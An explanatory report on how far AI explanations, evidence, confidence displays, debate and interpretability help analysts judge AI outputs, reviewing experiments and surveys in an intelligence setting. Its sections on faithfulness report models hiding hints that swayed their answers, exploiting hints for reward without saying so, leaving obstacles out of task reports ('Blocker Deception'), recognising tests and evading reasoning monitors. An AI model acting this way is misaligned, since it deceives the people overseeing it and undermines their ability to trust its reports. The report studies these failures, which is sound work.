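*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared giving people an AI's explanation with giving them evidence to judge for themselves. The 80 participants checked claims that other people had written to be misleading. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, while another saw ten Wikipedia passages and no verdict. The groups were about equally accurate (74% and 73%, compared with 59% for people with no help), but people took 1.01 minutes per claim with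 explanations and 2.53 minutes with passages.

When ChatGPT was right, people given its explanation judged 87% of claims correctly, and people given passages judged 79% correctly. When it was wrong, the figures were 35% and 54%. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. At that rate, people reading passages would make about four more correct judgements per 100 claims where ChatGPT was wrong and about six fewer where it was right. They would also take about 150 minutes longer. That trade-off could be worthwhile for someone approving strikes, but not for someone settling trivia questions. Even people who read the passages often missed ChatGPT's errors, since 54% is hardly better than guessing.

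In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed eight claims, with up to five minutes for each. Everyone saw the AI's verdict on each claim and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and some saw neither.

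People used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no measurable difference. This gap of 37 percentage points is much wider than the gaps with written reasons in the used-car experiment (12 points) and the tutoring experiment (9 points). The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and "do more research" is an easier choice than overruling the AI. Everyone had access to evidence, so the experiment also cannot show how much of the gap was due to it.

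People did read less when they were given an explanation. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. An enemy who planted a false report could exploit this by including precise figures.

### Cited sources and visible contradictions

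Many AI products link to documents instead of showing them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a language model that was wrong half the time. Each of its answers came with three links, an explanation, both, or neither. The table compares the results with those for cognitive forcing and for Wikipedia passages.

| Change | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Extra time per case |
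|---|---|---|---|
| Links added to a bare answer | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | 11–30 seconds |
| Explanation added to a bare answer | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | 2–10 seconds |
| Links added to an answer with an explanation | 78% → 80% | 83% → 77% | 13–23 seconds |
| Passages in place of ChatGPT's explanation | 87% → 79% | 65% → 46% | 91 seconds |
| Cognitive forcing in place of immediate advice | about 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% | 30 seconds in the waiting version |

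(People with passages did not see ChatGPT's verdict, so for them "accepted" means that they reached the same answer.)

Of the changes compared here, only links both raised acceptance of correct advice and lowered acceptance of wrong advice. Explanations raised acceptance of both. Passages and cognitive forcing lowered acceptance of both, but they lowered acceptance of wrong advice two or three times as much.

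Most participants (189 of 308) did not click on any links. When the model was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them, though some of that difference may be because careful people click more. The links also mostly led to accurate, relevant pages, which real systems cannot guarantee. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen, and 64% of their participants opened all of them. Putting evidence beside the answer instead of behind a link looks like an easy improvement.

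In a preliminary study, questioning the model rarely changed people's answers. The 16 participants could challenge ChatGPT with prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again." They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases.

Contradictions within an explanation were more useful. One wrong answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the population figures it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. In this experiment, a contradiction was a reliable sign of a wrong answer because none of the right answers contained one. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and all three were easy to spot.

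### Showing confidence, or using it to assign cases

A system can also tell people how sure it is, and the wording strongly affects whether they rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% that began "I'm completely sure it's". Such wording helps only if the confidence it expresses matches how often the system is right.

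Warren and colleagues' participants used 63% of the AI verdicts shown with high certainty and 47% of those shown with low certainty. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty was equally common among right and wrong verdicts. The certainty figure therefore changed which verdicts people used but did not help them find errors.

Even accurate confidence figures may not improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which showing the model's confidence brought people's trust closer to its real performance, but did not by itself improve the decisions they made together. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions with AI partners, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and its effect varied substantially with the quality of the AI's explanation. One version of the meal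 experiment added a warning when the AI was unsure, and people did no better with the warning than with the explanation alone.

A better use of confidence is to decide which cases people should judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and gave a verdict on each sentence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

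The researchers then tried ten kinds of AI help for the people judging these harder sentences. Showing the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made people rely on it too much. Showing only its search results and selected quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, or about 38 more sentences judged correctly than with unassisted people. The combination of people and AI beat either alone, so it passed Schemmer and colleagues' strict test.

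People working without help rated about 25 sentences an hour, and the researchers collected five or six ratings for each sentence, so each took about 13 minutes of human work. Assigning cases by confidence limits this work to 15% of them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a later experiment by Xu and colleagues that supports hiding the verdict. Seeing the model's answers led people to rely on them too much for low-confidence items, where human judgement was most needed.

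As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that revealed the AI's judgement became harmful. Agencies would therefore have to keep testing such a system after their staff had learned to use it. Another danger, specific to launchers, is that a decoy could lead the software to give a confident but wrong label, and the case would then never reach an analyst.

### Arguments on both sides

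If one persuasive argument misleads people, a second argument for the opposite answer might protect them. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false, and showed people the two arguments side by side. This reduced overreliance, but people were no more accurate than when they read Wikipedia passages. Jain and colleagues conclude from this result and a similar one by Bansal and colleagues that two-sided explanations reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

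In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and respond to each other over several rounds, and a person decides which is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19 with 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Each session took about 11 minutes. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

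The single adviser was persuasive. People ended up agreeing with it in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. People who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when the adviser argued against it.

Few agencies would use an adviser that is wrong half the time, though. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, they would do better with it than with debate once its accuracy exceeded about 70%. Debate is therefore most attractive when nobody knows how reliable the AI is, such as when an enemy has just started using decoys. But a launcher could be miles away by the end of an 11-minute debate session.

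In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar scientific topics in five experiments with 507 participants in total. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%). This supports the earlier result, but less strongly than the 16-point gain suggests, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the gain could come from people giving up a false belief without learning the right answer.

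Combining several people's judgements helped more. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% when the researchers took a vote among people who had read a debate, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when they weighted the votes by confidence. Accuracy did not improve in groups that talked after the debate, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. An agency that used debate would do better to have several analysts judge separately and then count their votes, though this multiplies the staff time.

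### The NSA's work on answers linked to sources

US intelligence researchers have built tools that link AI answers to evidence. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the National Security Agency's technical magazine The Next Wave, describes their work on retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant extracts to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. One prototype answers analysts' questions about a large set of documents. Another assigns a security classification to each line of a document and cites the official guidance it used.

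The most relevant prototype checks AI-written summaries. It breaks each summary and its source documents into separate assertions and compares them. Direct matches appear in green, assertions with similar meanings in purple, and assertions with no apparent source in yellow. An analyst can go straight to the yellow passages, which should make checking much easier, as Vasconcelos and colleagues recommend.

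The colours cannot reveal every error. A green sentence agrees with a report, but the report may be false. The software finds purple matches by calculating how similar two assertions are, and two assertions about a missile brigade could be very similar but contradict each other on whether it has left. The question-answering prototype is also poor at combining facts from many documents. If one report connects person A to person B and another connects B to C, the model may miss the link between A and C when it processes the reports in separate batches. An analyst who opened every cited source would not discover that a relevant report was missing.

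The researchers measured how well their software searched, not how well analysts judged its answers. They compared search methods on 120 general questions by having two language models pick the better summary of the results. GPT-4o picked the summary based on a search by meaning for 47% of the questions and the one based on a keyword search for 18%. The models tended to pick whichever summary came first, so the researchers counted a win only if a model picked the same summary in both orders.

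The article reports no test of whether analysts who see the colours catch more errors. The NSA could run one by planting false statements in summaries and giving analysts the summaries with and without the colours. It would also need to count how many true statements the analysts rejected.

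## Tests of whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its output

Researchers test a model's explanation much as the NSA could test its colour coding, by changing something, running the model again, and checking whether the output and the explanation change together. If software labels a vehicle a launcher and gives the tube on the vehicle's back as the reason, erasing the tube should lower the launcher score, and repainting the trees should not affect it. If the label stays the same without the tube but changes when the road junction is removed, the explanation was unfaithful, because it did not match what produced the output.

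Researchers can also change the model itself, for example by scrambling the numbers it learned in training. An explanation that looks the same afterwards can't depend much on what the model learned. With a language model, they can cut the stated reasoning short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need that reasoning to reach the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier tests of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models, in which the reasoning's effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

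These tests can mislead. A photograph with a grey square in place of the tube is unlike anything in the training data, and the launcher score may drop for that reason alone.

### A worked example with a planted hint

Suppose a tester gives a language model a written description of a vehicle and four possible answers: fuel truck, missile launcher, crane or bus.

1. The tester asks the question without a hint, and the model answers "fuel truck".
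2. The tester asks again but adds that an expert in radar imagery believes the answer is "missile launcher". The model now answers "missile launcher".
3. The tester reads the reasoning that came with the second answer.

Only the hint changed, so it probably caused the model to switch from "fuel truck" to "launcher". The reasoning is faithful on that point if it includes the expert's opinion as the deciding factor in a close case. It is unfaithful if it instead attributes the answer to the long cylinder and wide wheelbase, because the same features had just led the model to answer "fuel truck".

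Testers repeat this with many questions and count only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer:

Faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If a hint leads the model to switch its answer on 30 of 100 questions, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint on 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, since the hint may have had no effect on them.

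A high rate is only partial evidence that a model's explanations are faithful, because a model can mention the expert and invent the rest of its argument. The rate can also slightly understate how faithful the explanations are, because some models change a few answers whenever the wording changes, and the test counts these chance switches as unfaithful even though the hint didn't cause them.

### Early checks on heatmaps and stated reasoning

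In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of making heatmaps. They replaced an image classifier's learned numbers with random ones, which left it unable to recognise anything, and made the heatmaps again. Some methods produced very different maps, as they should. Others, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any training. An analyst who saw a crisp outline of a vehicle might have concluded that the software had based its output on the vehicle.

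Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in language models' written reasoning. Before each question, they showed the models several solved examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong. In their written reasoning, they justified A as the right answer to the question and almost never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell further when the prompt instead suggested a wrong answer, by as much as 36 percentage points across a set of reasoning tasks.

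Those models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, came before developers began training models to reason at length. Young cites a comparison in which newer "reasoning models" were substantially more faithful than other models, though it used only one kind of hint.

### How often reasoning models acknowledge a hint

In its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a long, careful-looking explanation was not a sign that the model had disclosed what changed its answer.

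Training the models to get more answers right made their reasoning only modestly more faithful, and the gains then levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. This matters to agencies that buy specialised models, because training can teach a model a shortcut without teaching it to report the shortcut. MilChat's training, for example, included no reward for reporting what had led to its answer.

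Young ran a larger version of the test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose developers publish the learned numbers. Several came out in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were text:

- a Stanford professor believes this is the answer;
- the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation;
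- a tag that looks like part of the dataset gives this as the answer;
- the automated grading system expects this answer;
- someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key.

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to position A, but it caused few switches.

The text hints caused 10,276 switches, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table shows six of the models. Its last column, calculated from the two before it, shows roughly how many times per 100 hinted questions a model switched to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint.

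| Model | Right answers without a hint | Switched to the hinted answer | Acknowledged the hint after switching | Unacknowledged switches per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 36.8% | 56.3% | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6% | 44.6% | 68.3% | 14 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 71.8% | 22.4% | 39.7% | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 41.2% | 74.8% | 10 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 73.3% | 34.0% | 81.0% | 6 |
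| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.8% | 20.2% | 73.1% | 5 |

Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledges hints by far the least often, but it leaves no more switches unexplained than Qwen3.5-27B because hints sway it half as often. An agency comparing models would need to know both how often hints sway each model and how often the model acknowledges them, and it could not infer either from test scores. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think got fewer questions right than DeepSeek-R1 but acknowledged hints more often. Young also found almost no relationship between a model's size and its faithfulness.

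Models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others: the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the grading system 77.7%, the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models seem more likely to mention an influence that looks improper than one that looks ordinary.

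This is the opposite of what would help in intelligence work. Few analysts will paste a stolen answer key into a question, but many will include last month's assessment or mention what their section head thinks. If those details sway the model and its reasoning cites only the imagery, the analyst may think the answer independently supports the office's view when it only repeats it.

### How much the measurement depends on the judge

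Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 (74.8%) is almost double Anthropic's (39%). Young suggests three reasons: the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since Anthropic tested it, and the two studies may have judged acknowledgement differently. The figures therefore don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

In Young's study, the choice of judge changed the results considerably. The main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint rather than just mentioning it. A second method searched for phrases such as "professor believes", counted any match as faithful, and sent the remaining cases to three other AI models. This method gave an overall faithfulness rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Sonnet. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under Sonnet and first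 under the second method.

Much of this disagreement is probably about how much an explanation must disclose to count as faithful. Suppose a model writes "the professor says launcher, but let me check", then argues for "launcher" when it would not have done so without the professor's opinion. The reader learns that the model saw the opinion, but not that it determined the answer. A phrase search counts this explanation as faithful, while a stricter judge may not. A cautious analyst might still find the mention useful as a reason to ask the model again without the professor's opinion. Young did not check either method against human judgements, so the ranges and the large differences between hints deserve more weight than any model's exact score.

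All of these figures describe the full reasoning, which many products hide or summarise. When Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hints, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained them, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression. Another explanation is that the questions asked for one choice out of four, and a short answer may contain no reasons. Either way, an analyst who sees only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

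### Why testers gain more than analysts

Imperfect faithfulness is a bigger problem for an analyst judging one output than for someone testing a model. Suppose an irrelevant cue sways 40 of 100 answers, and the model's reasoning reveals this in a quarter of those 40. That leaves 90 answers whose reasoning doesn't reveal the cue's influence, and the cue swayed 30 of them. After reading the reasoning for one of these 90 answers, the analyst should still estimate a 33% chance that the cue swayed it, down from 40% before reading. If the reasoning revealed the influence in 90% of the swayed answers, only 4 of the remaining 64 would be affected, or about 6%.

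The tester needs only one warning to discover that the cue affects the model. If the model acknowledges it at rate f, the chance of at least one acknowledgement among n swayed answers is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a model discloses a cue in 25% of the answers that the cue influenced, as Anthropic found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, someone who reads ten of those answers has a 94% chance of seeing at least one disclosure. At 2%, the highest rate consistent with the result for models that had learned to exploit hints, the chance is only 18% with ten answers and 87% with a hundred. These figures assume the answers are independent, so they may be too high, since a model that omits a cue once may omit it for every similar question.

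A testing team can therefore use a model's stated reasoning to find the "inappropriate criteria" that the 2020 intelligence ethics framework warns about, if the team reads a lot of that reasoning and tests each suspicion by changing the input.

### Obstacles left out of a report

Many newer systems carry out long tasks as agents, and the user mainly sees a report at the end. Faithfulness then includes whether the report mentions what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this kind of behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception".

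An omission like this can be worse than a bad reason. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to compare today's image of a clearing with last week's, but last week's file is missing. If the agent reports "no sign of new vehicles" without mentioning the missing file, nothing in the report looks suspicious, and the analyst could spot the problem only by opening the files.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, but an agency that uses the same model in its own software would have to add similar instructions and test them.

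Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less reassured by the stable scores elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested, so a similar score may be weaker evidence than before. The same problem would affect hint tests if a model wrote more complete reasoning when a question looked like a test. OpenAI has also found that its Astra models can evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instruct them to do so.

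### Tracing the steps inside a model

Hint tests can show that an explanation left something out, but not how the model reached its answer. Interpretability researchers try to find this out by examining the calculations inside the network.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, reached its answers. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations, using parts that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. For each question, they mapped how these parts influenced one another and the answer. They then tested the map by suppressing or altering the corresponding activity in the original model and checking whether the answer changed as the map predicted.

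For the question 36 + 59, the map showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The model presumably learned to describe addition from text that people wrote and to do addition through training on the answers, so its description did not have to match its method. The description is still a good way to check the sum, like the route through Fok and Weld's maze.

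In another case, the researchers asked for a calculation that the model could not do internally and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation ending in 4. The map showed that the model had worked backwards from 4 to choose an intermediate figure that would produce it. A hint test could have shown that the suggestion affected the answer, but the map also showed where the suggestion entered the calculation.

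These methods still cover little of what models do. Anthropic's researchers said their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried. Even in those cases, a map captured only part of the calculation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the map for a prompt of a few dozen words. Rudin's objection to separate explanations applies here too, since the map describes an imitation of the model that does not match it exactly. An analyst with ten minutes to judge a launcher label could not use such a map, though a laboratory investigating a serious error might.

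Those limits date from early 2025, and researchers have kept working on them, but coverage is still poor. In June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university research teams, stated, "Interpretability methods do not currently scale." The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years. Models have since advanced very quickly, which could make the work easier, because researchers can use AI to automate some of the analysis, or harder, because the systems they have to explain are more capable and complicated.

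For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by using the explanation itself to produce the answer. Young describes a method in which a language model translates a question into a short program, which a computer runs to get the answer. The program is therefore a faithful account of that last stage. A logistics officer could use this method to check how long a convoy's fuel will last. The program wouldn't explain why the model chose it, so the officer would still need to check that it represents the question correctly. The method would not help with identifying a blurred vehicle, because nobody knows how to write that task as a short program.

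### Faithfulness and accuracy are separate

Young's study shows how separate accuracy and faithfulness are. About 6.7% of the official answers in one of its two question sets are wrong. Those errors distort the models' accuracy scores but not their faithfulness scores, because a tester doesn't need to know the right answer to see whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint.

In all four cases in the next table, the launcher software outputs "launcher" because of the road junction behind the vehicle, which is a bad reason.

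| | The vehicle is a launcher, so the label is right | The vehicle is a fuel truck, so the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful:** the explanation cites the junction | The analyst sees a bad reason and may reject a correct label | The analyst sees a bad reason and has grounds to recheck |
| **Unfaithful:** the explanation cites a tube | The analyst accepts a correct label for a reason the software did not use | The analyst may take a fuel pipe for a missile tube and accept a false label |

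In the top row, the analyst sees the same explanation whether the label is right or wrong. The analyst can tell from it that the label has little support, but not whether the label is false. The sensible response is to disregard the label and judge the vehicle from the picture.

The case in the bottom row is more dangerous because nothing prompts the analyst to take a second look. But if the picture clearly shows no tube, the analyst may still catch the error, because the explanation includes a detail that can be checked against the picture.

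The software can mislabel an object even when it relies on a sensible feature and the explanation shows this accurately. If it relies on the tube, for example, a decoy with a convincing tube will still produce a false label. Perfectly faithful explanations would therefore not make the labels more accurate, but they would let the people responsible for the software find out which features it uses, correct its training where those features are poor, and warn analysts where an enemy could imitate them.

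### What AI Forge asks researchers to build

AI Forge is the programme that the 2025 AI Action Plan called for. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on testing AI. A workshop in January 2026 brought together eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on its research problems. DARPA wants to move beyond explanations in routine settings to what it calls "operational interpretability", which should help personnel understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty and anticipate its failures. It sets five challenges:

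- **Causes:** find which internal mechanisms produce a decision and how they will behave under stress, so that operators can predict what the model will do. DARPA notes that many current methods show only that a feature was correlated with the output.
- **Slow failures:** trace a failure that emerges after many steps back to its origin, without access to the model's internals, and keep verifiable records of what happened.
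- **Automation:** generate explanations suited to different users, from text, images, audio and other sensors, and continuously verify them.
- **Agents:** reconstruct why a system took a series of actions, including its goals, plans, use of tools and changes to its memory.
- **Scientific discovery:** check results from AI systems that know more than the experts evaluating them, and package the evidence so that others can audit it.

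The challenge on agents is most directly relevant to obstacles that an agent leaves out of its report. A full trace would show that the agent had failed to open last week's file even if the report didn't mention it. The challenge on causes would extend the kind of tracing Anthropic did from single questions to systems in use.

Experts can't explain every output by hand, but in its challenge on automation, DARPA warns that simply automating the job risks "creating fluent but unfaithful narratives, leading to a dangerous sense of over-trust". Evidence supports both concerns. Models' explanations often omit factors that influenced their outputs, and the tutors who read GPT-4's fluent reasoning accepted more of its wrong advice. DARPA wants verification built into the automation so that explanations do not become "a vector for deception or an independent source of error".

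The tests described here could provide that verification. If a program attributes a "launcher" label to the tube in an image, a second program could erase the tube, run the classifier again, and withhold the explanation if the score hardly changed. This would catch some unfaithful explanations within seconds, but it would not catch a decoy, because the explanation would pass the test even though the label was false.

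DARPA says researchers must measure their methods with "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks", but it does not specify in its five challenges that operators should catch more wrong outputs. A tool could help operators predict the model's answers very well without making them any better at judging the vehicle, as happened with the radiologists in DARPA's previous programme. Adding a trial that tests analysts on cases with known answers would cost little compared with the research.

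The Federation of American Scientists also proposes that agencies prefer more interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes work, though it acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to rank systems by interpretability. Agencies could start with a hint test, which is simpler because it needs no access to a model's internals. A buyer could take a few hundred old cases with known answers and add a superior's mistaken opinion or an outdated assessment to each. The buyer would then record how often each supplier's model changes its answer and how often its explanation mentions the added material as the reason.

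## Surveys and interviews with analysts, officers and officials

A supplier's model could pass a hint test and still be of little use if officials refused to act on its outputs. Researchers have therefore asked people in national security what would lead them to trust AI. The answers indicate what would make these people comfortable with an output, but not whether they would get better at telling right outputs from wrong.

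### What senior British officials asked for

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers and senior officials, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise on election security, in which 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies discussed outputs from a fictional but plausible classifier.

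The officials scrutinised the AI's findings much more closely than they normally would other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted interpretable evidence to corroborate the findings. A minority also asked about the system's past performance, training and evaluation. One participant would have needed to hear from experts and get assurance about the model before making a policy decision. Several thought a formal scheme for approving models would help.

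Most of this is a request for assurance and verification. Even the interviewee who discussed explainability for language models wanted accurate citations so that analysts could verify the information.

The officials were generally more confident that AI could identify events than that it could determine their causes. Hughes and colleagues don't explicitly say why, but a likely reason is that events are easier to check. Suppose software reports that 2,000 accounts posted the same false polling date within an hour. An official can check this by asking to see the posts, much as a person can trace the route through Fok and Weld's maze. If the software also attributes the posts to a foreign government, the official may be unable to confirm that from the posts, which could look the same if a domestic group had written them.

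The officials held this view when there was no robust process for assuring AI systems, so a good test record might narrow the gap. But such a record is harder to build for judgments about causes, because testers seldom know for certain who was behind an operation.

The officials thought AI findings could trigger an investigation or guide the search for more information, but could not justify high-stakes action on their own. This rule is sensible if the extra checking is quick. But Hughes and colleagues warn that checking outputs by hand could use up the time the AI saved, and that analysts who do without AI may miss patterns in the growing volume of data.

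People can also reject a machine's output when it is correct. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead.

The exercise tested what raised officials' confidence and did not score whether their decisions were right. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. Hughes and colleagues expected demand for assurance to fall as AI became part of daily life. Such familiarity would be a poor reason to ask for less assurance, since an official does not learn a classified system's error rate by using a chatbot at home.

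### Technical detail in reports to ministers

The 16 officials differed widely in how much they knew about AI. Those with technical expertise led the discussion, and parts of it excluded the others. One participant, who admitted to knowing "so little about AI", did not feel confident enough to decide anything.

Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend presenting technical information in layers, with an assessment that non-technical readers can always understand and an annex on the system's performance and limitations available on request. They also recommend short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings, basic training for decision-makers and their staff, and formal accreditation of AI systems used in intelligence.

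In most cases, their interviewees thought, the final report need say no more about AI than that analysts had used it. Sometimes even that might be too much. If AI only helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it could overload the reader, and details about a particular tool could lead a minister to give its findings too much weight. The analyst remains responsible for the technical measures and simplifies them in stages:

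1. The analyst receives detailed figures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data.
2. The analyst reduces these to two measures: how accurate the model is and how consistent it has been in the past.
3. The analyst combines the two into a single rating of "statistical confidence".
4. That rating helps the analyst choose a standard term for the report, such as "likely", and a statement of how sound the evidence is.

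This matches how British analysts already handle uncertainty from human sources, but a single rating can leave out information the reader needs. Suppose two programs each examine 200 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The first correctly labels 60 vehicles as launchers but misses the other 40 launchers. The second finds all 100 launchers but also labels 40 fuel trucks as launchers. Both classify 80% of the vehicles correctly. On this evidence, a "launcher" label from the first program is very reliable, while one from the second is right only 71% of the time (100 of 140).

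A minister deciding whether to approve a strike needs the figure for that label, but may not know to ask for the annex that contains it. The analyst could prevent this by choosing the report's term based on how often that kind of output is right, rather than on the system's overall accuracy.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, combined a survey with a test of behaviour. They gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own.

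The teammate was either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described it as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing both. Regardless of the description, they randomised whether the teammate's advice was right, and half of the versions of the advice were wrong.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after an AI's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a progression from excessive distrust, through automation bias, to appropriate reliance. Their measure of background combines knowledge of AI, experience of using it and familiarity with it from news and conversation. Few people had much knowledge, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both quiz questions about AI correctly.

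The switching rates support this account's claim about people with a moderate background better than its claims about those with the least or the most. People with the most background switched less often than the people who supposedly distrusted AI too much, so a low rate by itself could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness.

The curve still suggests a risk in giving staff a short course on AI. If a little knowledge makes people overconfident, the course might move staff from the first group into the second. But the experiment did not train anyone, so it did not test whether this would happen.

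Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
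|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Agree that AI is more accurate than people, minus those who disagree | −7 points | +27 points |
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after an AI's advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after a human analyst's advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
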